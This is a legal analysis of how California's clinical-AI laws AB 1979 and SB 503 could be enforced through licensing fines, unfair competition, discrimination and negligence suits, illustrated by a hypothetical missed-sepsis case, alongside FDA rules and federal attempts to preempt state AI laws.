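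Prosecutors could in theory seek harsher penalties, because practicing medicine without a license is a crime under section 2052 of the Business and Professions Code, with a fine of up to $10,000 and possible jail time. But a district attorney would have to persuade a jury that a hospital practiced medicine by deploying a program, which is much harder than proving that a person with a forged diploma did.

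### The penalties that legislators removed

Early versions of AB 1979 were tougher on hospitals. They referred to existing misdemeanor provisions for health facilities and clinics, under which a conviction can bring a fine of up to $1,000 and up to 180 days in jail, according to Assembly privacy committee staff. They also made every violation "unfair competition", which would have left no doubt that the attorney general could sue.

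On 2 July, legislators removed the unfair competition clause and replaced the misdemeanor provisions with the State Department of Public Health's administrative powers. The July text, reproduced by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, cited section 1280.3 of the Health and Safety Code for health facilities and a separate section for clinics.

Section 1280.3 allows the largest fines against hospitals for "immediate jeopardy", which means that a hospital's failure to meet a licensing requirement has caused, or is likely to cause, a patient's serious injury or death. Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 1280.3* gives maximums of $75,000 for the first such penalty, $100,000 for the second and $125,000 for each later one. The department may fine a hospital up to $25,000 for less serious violations and may not fine it for minor ones.

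The final text of AB 1979 includes none of this. Legislators also moved the hospital duties from the Health and Safety Code to the Business and Professions Code, next to SB 503, perhaps to keep the two laws together or to save the department money. Assembly Appropriations staff had predicted that checking compliance would cost the department "an unknown amount."

The hospital association had dropped its opposition without requiring this change. The bill still contained the fines on 30 July, when Farouk confirmed in a letter that the association was neutral.

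The change of code matters because section 1280.3 limits its $25,000 fines to violations of "this chapter", which covers health facilities, and of the regulations under it. Its larger fines depend on "requirements of licensure". AB 1979 is now outside that chapter, and its text does not make compliance a condition of a hospital's license. The department could argue that obeying laws on patient care is an implied condition, but the deletion of an express clause would weaken that argument.

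According to the bill's official digest in July, the new duties on facilities would expand the scope of a crime. According to the final digest, only the bill's privacy rules for chatbots expand criminal law.

### What the health department can still do

The California Department of Public Health can still fine a hospital if the hospital's use of AI also breaks an ordinary licensing rule. Its 2018 announcement, *CDPH Issues Penalties to 13 Hospitals*, lists two penalties that did not require a law on AI, both against Ventura County Medical Center for failing to follow established policies on a patient's treatment and care. The penalties were $69,930 for a 2015 case and $87,412.50 for a 2016 case.

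A hospital's written policy might require nurses to call a doctor when a patient with an infection becomes confused. If staff stop doing so because they rely on a sepsis alert, the department could cite the hospital for ignoring its own policy. Keeping AI policies short and vague to avoid such citations would be a mistake, because a jury may think worse of a hospital that gave nurses no instructions than of one whose nurse failed to follow them.

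Section 1280.3 also requires the department to fine a hospital $15,000 for its first violation of the state's nurse staffing rules and $30,000 for each later one. The department can add an immediate jeopardy penalty if the shortage harmed a patient. A hospital can avoid the staffing fine if the shortfall was unpredictable and it used up its on-call list, but not if it chose to run a ward below the required staffing level because software was monitoring the patients. The nurses who sponsored AB 1979 feared that hospitals would replace nurses with software in this way, and these fines may do more to prevent it than AB 1979's own enforcement clause.

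Section 1280.3 covers hospitals but not doctors' offices or clinics. The California Department of Public Health's *State Enforcement Actions* describes the section as used mainly when there is an imminent danger of death or serious bodily harm, so the department is unlikely to pursue a hospital for rushing its doctors unless a patient has been seriously harmed or nearly was.

The department could also write a licensing regulation on clinical AI. A hospital that violated it would be violating its licensing rules, so section 1280.3 would apply. Assembly Appropriations staff estimated the one-time cost of regulations under the April bill at hundreds of thousands of dollars, much less than the cost of the staffing the department once said it would need for SB 503.

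### Unfair competition and discrimination suits

SB 503 relies even more on other laws for enforcement. GovBuddy's copy of the bill contains no penalty, no regulator and no right for patients to sue. California courts generally allow a private lawsuit under a statute only if legislators intended one, so a patient probably can't sue a hospital simply for failing to monitor its software or for breaching its duties under AB 1979.

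The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is the most promising substitute for both. It covers any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent business act or practice", and breaking another statute can count as an unlawful practice even if that statute sets no penalty. The attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Judges have some discretion over what counts as one violation. If a court counted each patient as a separate violation, a hospital that used unlawful software on 1,000 people could owe up to $2.5 million.

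A hospital would argue that legislators rejected enforcement under California's Unfair Competition Law when they deleted the unfair competition clause from AB 1979. That argument is fairly weak, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices even when the statute violated has no such clause, and AB 1979 preserves enforcement agencies' other remedies.

Cost and lack of information are bigger obstacles. Assembly Appropriations staff estimated that enforcing the April version might cost the state's Department of Justice hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. That would pay for a few cases, not regular hospital inspections. Prosecutors would also have to find violations, and SB 503 doesn't require anyone to send them the documentation.

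The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is less useful to patients. They can sue only if they lost money or property, and they can recover money the hospital took from them but not damages for an injury or death. Courts of appeal have also held that the UCL doesn't apply to government bodies, so patients probably can't use it to sue county hospitals or the University of California's medical centers.

Patients may also struggle to recover damages under discrimination law. SB 503 takes its list of protected characteristics from the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which lets victims recover at least $4,000 per offense. But courts usually require proof of intentional discrimination in an Unruh case, except for some disability claims. A hospital whose alert misses Spanish speakers more often than other patients might breach SB 503 without intending to treat anyone worse. Evidence that the hospital knew about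 the disparity and did nothing would help a patient's case, but would not by itself prove intent.

Section 11135 of the Government Code fits such a case better because it also covers practices with a discriminatory effect. It applies to programs that receive state money, and most hospitals receive it through Medi-Cal, the state's insurance program for people with low incomes. A patient who sues under it can ask a court to order changes but can't collect damages.

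Under SB 503, compliance is no defense to a claim of unlawful discrimination. A hospital could monitor its alert every month, follow all the developer's recommendations and still be held liable. That makes sense if the hospital found a serious disparity and did nothing about it. A hospital that promptly fixed the disparity could use those facts to dispute intent, because the law bars compliance as a defense but doesn't exclude evidence of what the hospital did.

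### Using the new laws in a negligence suit

Most claims over an injury will be for negligence. The patient has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused harm. AB 1979 and SB 503 could help the patient prove the first two.

Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant violated a statute and the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. Lawyers call this negligence per se. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

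The presumption is most useful when a statute sets a definite rule, and AB 1979's ban on AI that independently performs licensed functions is fairly definite. If a hospital's software discharged a patient without a clinician, the patient's lawyer could prove the violation without first proving how careful hospitals behave.

The duty to take "reasonable steps" to preserve clinicians' judgment is much less useful to the patient, because to prove a violation she must show that the hospital acted unreasonably, as she would in an ordinary negligence case. SB 503 falls somewhere in between, since its "reasonable efforts" standard has the same weakness, but a hospital that never checked an identified system plainly didn't "regularly monitor" it.

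Even without the presumption, a lawyer can use the statutes to argue that a competent hospital should have known about a risk. After January 2027, a hospital will find it hard to claim that it was never told to consider the risks of biased software or of clinicians being unable to disagree with an alert.

California's cap on damages for medical negligence gives families with large claims a good reason to sue the software developer as well as the hospital. The cap limits compensation for losses such as grief and the loss of a relative's companionship, but not for lost income or medical bills. For a death, it rises to $700,000 in 2027, with separate caps for individual professionals and for institutions. The cap generally doesn't protect a software developer, because a developer isn't a health care provider.

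### AB 316 and the developer's share

AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars the defense that an AI caused harm autonomously. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* is worded broadly enough to cover the developer, the hospital and the clinician in a single case.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no examples of defendants who had used the defense successfully. Its best example of an attempt came from Canada, where Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

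Technology companies worried that the bill would also keep out legitimate evidence about an AI system. Amendments on 2 September 2025 clarified which defenses and evidence defendants could still use (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025). Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, and blame others. One supporter acknowledged that the bill did not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

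AB 316's ban on the defense that an AI acted on its own may be even narrower than it looks. A developer could still argue that its model learned a harmful pattern that no reasonable test would have revealed. This is close to the banned defense, but the developer can present it as an argument about foreseeability, which AB 316 allows. Because the developer can't simply blame the model, it has to explain what it tested and why it missed the problem, and the patient's experts can then challenge that explanation.

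A patient might also claim that the software was a defective product. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defect even if it was careful. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim that the design of a hospital's ordering software had contributed to a patient's injury. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a consumer chatbot proceed. Both decisions only allowed a case to continue, and neither applied California law.

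A hospital usually isn't strictly liable for the tools it uses in treatment, because it provides a service and does not sell the tools. It is liable for its own negligence and that of its employees, including most nurses. California generally bars hospitals from employing doctors, but a hospital may still have to pay for an independent doctor's mistake if the patient reasonably believed the doctor worked for the hospital.

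Courts have set few precedents on AI itself, so Michelle Mello and Neel Guha drew largely on lawsuits over ordinary software in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024). They found that the difficulty of proving a specific design defect in a complex model is a serious obstacle for patients, and they advised hospitals to negotiate contracts that make developers bear more of the risk. Such a contract determines whether the hospital or the developer must reimburse the other, but it doesn't stop an injured patient from suing either one.

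### A missed case of sepsis

Suppose that in February 2027 a 60-year-old woman is in a private hospital with pneumonia. Her primary language is Spanish. At 9 p.m. she is confused and breathing fast, both possible signs of sepsis. Her nurse considers calling the doctor, but the hospital's AI alert system rates her as low risk, so he decides to wait. At 2 a.m. her blood pressure collapses, and she dies the next day.

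In the earlier example, a hospital's sepsis alert catches 80 percent of cases among English speakers and 60 percent among Spanish speakers. The hospital's records vendor developed the alert, and the hospital chose the threshold.

| Party | Possible lawsuit | Possible action by the state |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Negligence | Discipline by the nursing board |
| Doctor on call | Malpractice, if she knew of the warning signs and did nothing | Discipline by the Medical Board |
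| Hospital | The nurse's negligence and its own | Licensing fines; a UCL suit |
| Developer | Negligence, defective design or failure to warn | A UCL suit over SB 503 |

The nurse did not violate AB 1979, because its duties fall on the hospital. His liability depends on whether a careful nurse would have called the doctor at 9 p.m. despite the low score. Other nurses would testify about that, and the patient's confusion would count heavily against him. AB 316 stops him from arguing that the software alone caused the death, but he can still argue that it was reasonable to trust a tool his employer had told him to use.

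Jurors might be more sympathetic to a nurse who missed a problem that the AI also missed than to one who dismissed a correct alert. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Nearly three-quarters sided with the patient when AI had spotted the bleed, compared with about half when the AI had missed it too. The comparison with radiologists is weaker for a nurse at the bedside, who saw signs that the software may not have had.

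A clinician who delays care because of a reassuring AI score is very unlikely to face a criminal charge. In 2022 a Tennessee jury convicted the nurse RaDonda Vaught of criminally negligent homicide after she overrode a medication cabinet's safeguards and gave a patient the wrong drug. The case frightened many nurses, but Vaught had ignored several warnings. California requires much more than an ordinary mistake for involuntary manslaughter, and such a delay would rarely meet that standard.

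The doctor is probably not liable if nobody called her. She would be more likely to be liable if she had looked at the chart from home, seen the fast breathing and relied on the score.

The hospital must normally pay for the nurse's negligence because he is its employee. Its own liability depends largely on what it told him to do. If its policy was to call a doctor about any worrying patient, whatever the alert showed, the hospital probably complied with AB 1979. If its policy was not to wake doctors unless the alert fired, it took away much of the nurse's ability to use his judgment, and the family could argue that the hospital breached AB 1979 and that the breach caused the delay.

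A licensing board would have no grounds for an injunction under AB 1979 in either version, because a licensed nurse was caring for the patient and no software was practicing a profession on its own. The health department could fine the hospital if the nurse ignored a written policy or the ward was below its required staffing level, but not just for breaching AB 1979.

SB 503 matters because of the patient's language. If the hospital had never compared the alert's results by language, the family would argue that it should have identified and monitored the risk. If the hospital had found the 20-point gap a year earlier and done nothing, the case for negligence would be much stronger. The hospital's lawyers might try to keep the findings out of court, since section 1157 of the Evidence Code generally shields the records of medical staff committees that review the quality of care. That protection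 encourages frank reviews, but it can hide the best evidence of what a hospital knew. Figures an administrator compiled for other purposes are harder to shield.

The developer's liability depends on what it tested and disclosed. If it knew but did not tell the hospital that the alert worked less well when nurses left symptom fields blank, the family has a good claim for failure to warn. Much of the blame would shift to the hospital if the developer had warned it in writing and recommended a fix. The documents that SB 503 requires would therefore be important in court.

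### Proving that the alert made a difference

The family also has to prove that better conduct would probably have saved her. California courts generally do not compensate the family for a lost chance of survival that was 50 percent or less. If the experts agree that she would have had only a 40 percent chance of survival even with antibiotics at 9 p.m., the family will probably lose, however badly the hospital behaved.

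For the claim about bias, the family must also show that correcting the bias would more likely than not have helped this patient. In the earlier example, the alert missed 20 of the 50 Spanish speakers with sepsis. A lower threshold for Spanish speakers would have caught ten of those 20, so on these figures alone the chance that it would have helped this patient is exactly even, which is not enough. Getting interpreters to admissions sooner would have caught eight of the 20, which lowers the chance to 40 percent.

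An expert can get better evidence than these averages by running the same model on the patient's own data with the lower threshold. If the model would have flagged her at 8:30 p.m., the family has strong evidence that the lower threshold would have mattered. If her score stayed below any sensible threshold, the hospital's choice of threshold didn't cause her death, though the model's design might have.

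The expert can do this only if the right records still exist. The family's lawyer should quickly ask the hospital and developer to preserve:

- the log of the patient's scores and of what the nurse saw on his screen
- the version of the model and the threshold in use that night
- her vital signs, including when staff entered each one
- the hospital's policies, training records and staffing for that shift
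- earlier complaints about the alert and comparisons between patient groups
- the developer's test results, warnings and recommendations

The model version is the easiest of these to lose, because a developer may replace it in a routine update. The family also has little time to sue a health care provider, generally one year from when it discovered, or should have discovered, the negligence. If a county runs the hospital, the family normally has to file a claim with the county within six months.

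Suppose a jury awards the family $400,000 for lost income and other financial losses and $600,000 for the loss of the patient's companionship. The jury assigns 30 percent of the fault to the nurse, 20 percent to the hospital and 50 percent to the developer. The hospital pays for the nurse's share as well as its own, so it and the developer each owe $300,000 of the $600,000. The family can collect the full $400,000 from either one, and the two can then argue about how to divide it.

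If the developer persuades the court that the nurse's failure to call was a superseding cause, the developer would not be liable and the hospital would have to pay the whole $1 million. AB 2575 would have barred that argument, so it would sometimes have saved hospitals money, although they opposed it.

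## Federal regulation and attempts to override state AI laws

AB 1979 and SB 503 can help an injured patient only if federal law does not override (preempt) them. Since December 2025 the White House has tried to stop states from regulating AI, but as of December 2026 Congress has passed no law that does so. The leading bill in Congress would mostly leave rules for hospitals in force, but SB 503's duties on developers are at greater risk.

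### What the FDA regulates

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and decides whether companies may sell them and for which uses. States license hospitals and health professionals and decide who may practice medicine. The FDA can demand evidence that a sepsis alert works, but it doesn't check whether a ward has enough nurses to respond.

Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The agency's latest guidance, dated 29 January 2026 and transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), sets out four conditions. Software is not a device if it meets all of them:

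- It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

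The FDA reads the third condition to mean that software should offer options rather than a single directive. It relaxed this position in January. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will not enforce its device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

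Whether software benefits from the new policy depends heavily on urgency. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit, but if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours, the FDA still regulates it as a device. The agency reasons that automation bias gets worse when a clinician has no time to consider other information.

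| Software | FDA's position | Decision support under the California laws? |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Device | Yes, if it uses AI |
| X-ray triage tool | Device | Yes |
| Alert based on hourly pulse and oxygen readings | Device | Yes, if it uses AI |
| Software that recommends one antibiotic from the patient's history | No enforcement, if it meets the other conditions | Yes, if it uses AI |
| Drug interaction warning | Not a device, if the clinician can review its basis | Yes, if it uses AI |
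| Summary of a patient's record | Not a device, on the same condition | Doubtful |

The products in the last three rows can reach a hospital without FDA review, so SB 503's documents may be the best evidence a hospital gets about them. Those in the first three are subject to both federal and state rules. But many sepsis models have been running in hospitals for years without FDA clearance, and the guidance is not binding, so a hospital shouldn't assume the FDA has reviewed its sepsis alert.

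The FDA's fourth condition resembles AB 1979's duty to preserve professional judgment, but the FDA's condition concerns how the developer designs the software. A treatment recommender might show its sources and reasoning clearly enough to satisfy the FDA, but if a hospital gives its doctors ten seconds to read them, only the state law addresses the problem.

The rules for generative AI medical devices are less settled. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess these devices before and after they go on sale. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's plan to rate a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports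 that provider groups want the agency to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that these companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. If software can examine a patient and prescribe a drug, approving it starts to look like licensing a practitioner, which is the states' job.

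### The White House's campaign against state laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for any money left over from a federal broadband program after they have paid to build their networks.

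An executive order can instruct federal agencies but can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each of the administration's moves. The task force must persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law.

The reported lawsuits over state AI laws have little to do with hospitals. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, a broad law against algorithmic discrimination. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudification" software, which makes fake nude images of real people.

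Colorado replaced its law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new version relies on notices, and EPIC complained that it drops many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have caused the change, but the episode suggests that a state could weaken a law under federal pressure without losing in court.

In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that Colorado had already repealed the law at the center of the proposal. When the commission asked for comments on the proposal, EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

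The federal attempts to override state AI laws include no general exemption for health care or professional licensing. The executive order lists subjects that its proposed federal law should leave to the states, including child safety and states' own purchases of AI, but the list doesn't include health care or licensing. The list also applies only to the proposed law, so it doesn't limit the task force or the funding condition.

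Reports have linked the funding condition to the narrowing of Louisiana's 2026 AI bills, but the evidence is weak for the bill on AI scribes. Four months after the order, legislators dropped the patient's right to refuse. The timing fits, but that right would have bound clinicians, not AI companies, and opposition from doctors or hospitals could explain the change equally well.

California can't protect its broadband money by giving up only these two laws, because it has many other AI laws. One of them, SB 53, regulates the largest AI developers and is a more obvious target.

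### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and, in exchange, barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

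The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve both generally applicable laws and rules for those who deploy or use AI. Broadband Breakfast lists no separate exemption for health care or licensing, but these two exemptions would protect most of the rules that hospitals and clinicians follow.

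On 19 November Trahan proposed going further and making the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. Her position matters more after the midterm elections because Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the election result could bring a federal standard but won't end the differences between states. President Trump could still veto a bill that he thought left states too much power.

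### How exposed AB 1979 and SB 503 are

GovBuddy's copies of the two final texts show whom each clause binds, which largely determines its risk.

| Provision | Whom it binds | Risk of preemption |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1979: preserve clinicians' judgment | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | Low |
| AB 1979: no AI direction of unlicensed staff in licensed functions | The same | Low |
| AB 1979: no AI performing licensed functions independently | The same | Low now, but could rise |
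| AB 1979: medical privacy rules for chatbots | Chatbot companies | Low to moderate |
| SB 503: identify systems that may be biased | Developers and deployers | Moderate for developers, low for deployers |
| SB 503: reduce the risk of bias | Developers | Moderate |
| SB 503: supply a risk statement and documentation | Developers | Highest |
| SB 503: monitor systems and respond to bias | Deployers | Low |

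The documentation duty is the most exposed to preemption because it is a risk transparency rule for developers, which is what H.R. 9925 would restrict. The outcome depends largely on how the final bill defines "developer". If the term covers only companies that build the most powerful general models, the vendor of a sepsis alert would still have to give hospitals the documentation. Under Trahan's floor, SB 503 would survive if it were judged more protective.

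Losing this duty would hurt hospitals because they would still have to monitor for bias, but without the developer's account of the training data and tests. A large hospital system could demand the same documents in its contracts, but a small clinic has less bargaining power and might not get them.

The duty to reduce bias faces a different challenge. The FTC's theory, which began with the executive order, is that a state may be forcing companies to deceive customers if it makes them alter truthful AI outputs. This theory fits SB 503 poorly, because fixing a sepsis alert that misses too many Spanish speakers would make its warnings more accurate. It fits a little better in a case like Optum's, where the software may have predicted costs correctly. Even there, a developer could comply without falsifying anything by having the software predict illness instead.

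Federal device law is a more serious obstacle for some products. A federal statute bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that differ from or add to the federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the statute usually doesn't override state law when the FDA cleared a device because it was similar to one already on sale. Most AI devices reach the market that way. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court held that the statute generally does override state claims when a device went through the FDA's stricter approval process. Developers of the few AI products approved under that process would have the best argument against SB 503.

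A developer may also need new FDA clearance before it releases a significantly changed model. That could delay a correction for bias, but it doesn't make the federal and state requirements incompatible, because SB 503 requires only "reasonable efforts". A developer that warned its customers and applied for clearance promptly would have a good case that it had complied.

AB 1979's ban on AI that performs licensed functions independently could become harder to defend. In 2018 the FDA authorized software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a clinician interpreting the images. If that diagnosis is a licensed function, a California clinic that uses the software as intended may break state law. The developer could then argue that California is forbidding a use the FDA has found safe.

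Courts have ruled both ways in similar conflicts over FDA-approved drugs. In 2014 a federal judge blocked Massachusetts from banning an approved opioid, but in 2025 a federal appeals court let West Virginia restrict an approved abortion drug. California's position is stronger than Massachusetts's was, because AB 1979 leaves the product on sale and requires only that a licensed person take part. California's position would weaken if the FDA authorized many devices whose whole purpose is to work without a licensed person.

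The chatbot clause binds AI companies, so the task force is more likely to target it than a rule about nurses. But the clause applies a general medical privacy law to those companies, and privacy is not among the three areas in H.R. 9925.

### The case against 50 sets of rules

Through the end of July 2026, Manatt Health counted 33 new state laws on AI in health care, from more than 280 bills. The count therefore leaves out AB 1979 and SB 503.

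Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that hospitals should expect a "patchwork" of rules for the next one to two years, which could cause problems for health systems and technology companies that operate nationally. If companies face "50 different hoops", he said, they may decide that smaller states are "not worth it". He hopes for an overarching federal framework, and his coalition is working with states to make their rules more consistent. The coalition has an interest in the outcome because it publishes a model card that could become a common standard.

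The arithmetic supports his point about small states. If a vendor must spend $100,000 to comply with one state's rules, that is $500 per hospital in a state with 200 hospitals but $10,000 per hospital in a state with ten, and the vendor might reasonably decide not to sell in the smaller state. Losing vendors is a bigger danger for Rhode Island than for California, whose market is too large for most vendors to ignore.

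State AI rules burden hospitals more when they conflict than when they merely differ. A medical group with clinics in Louisiana, Rhode Island and California could tell every patient aloud about its AI scribe, ask everyone in the room for permission, and have the clinician check each note. That routine would satisfy much of what all three states require. Differing definitions are harder to manage, because a hospital system may have to classify the same product separately in each state and repeat the work after every update.

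The main argument for state action is the lack of federal rules. Horowitz (2026) reports in *States are writing their own playbook* that the federal government is still struggling to write AI rules. Randi Seigel, a partner at Manatt, told him that the FDA may eventually do more about generative AI but that it is too early to know what the rules will be. Meanwhile, the federal health technology office has proposed dropping its disclosure requirements for predictive tools. WilmerHale notes that while Newsom was deciding on California's bills in September, leading AI executives were in Washington endorsing self-regulation.

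State officials don't necessarily want to regulate AI alone. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

Preemption without federal rules to replace the state ones would give vendors consistency but leave patients with less protection. Trahan's floor would avoid that, but it would only partly answer Anderson's objection, because any state could still add requirements. A sensible compromise would be one national format for developers' documents, with states free to regulate how hospitals use the software. A vendor could then prepare the documents once for all its customers, including the ten hospitals in a small state.
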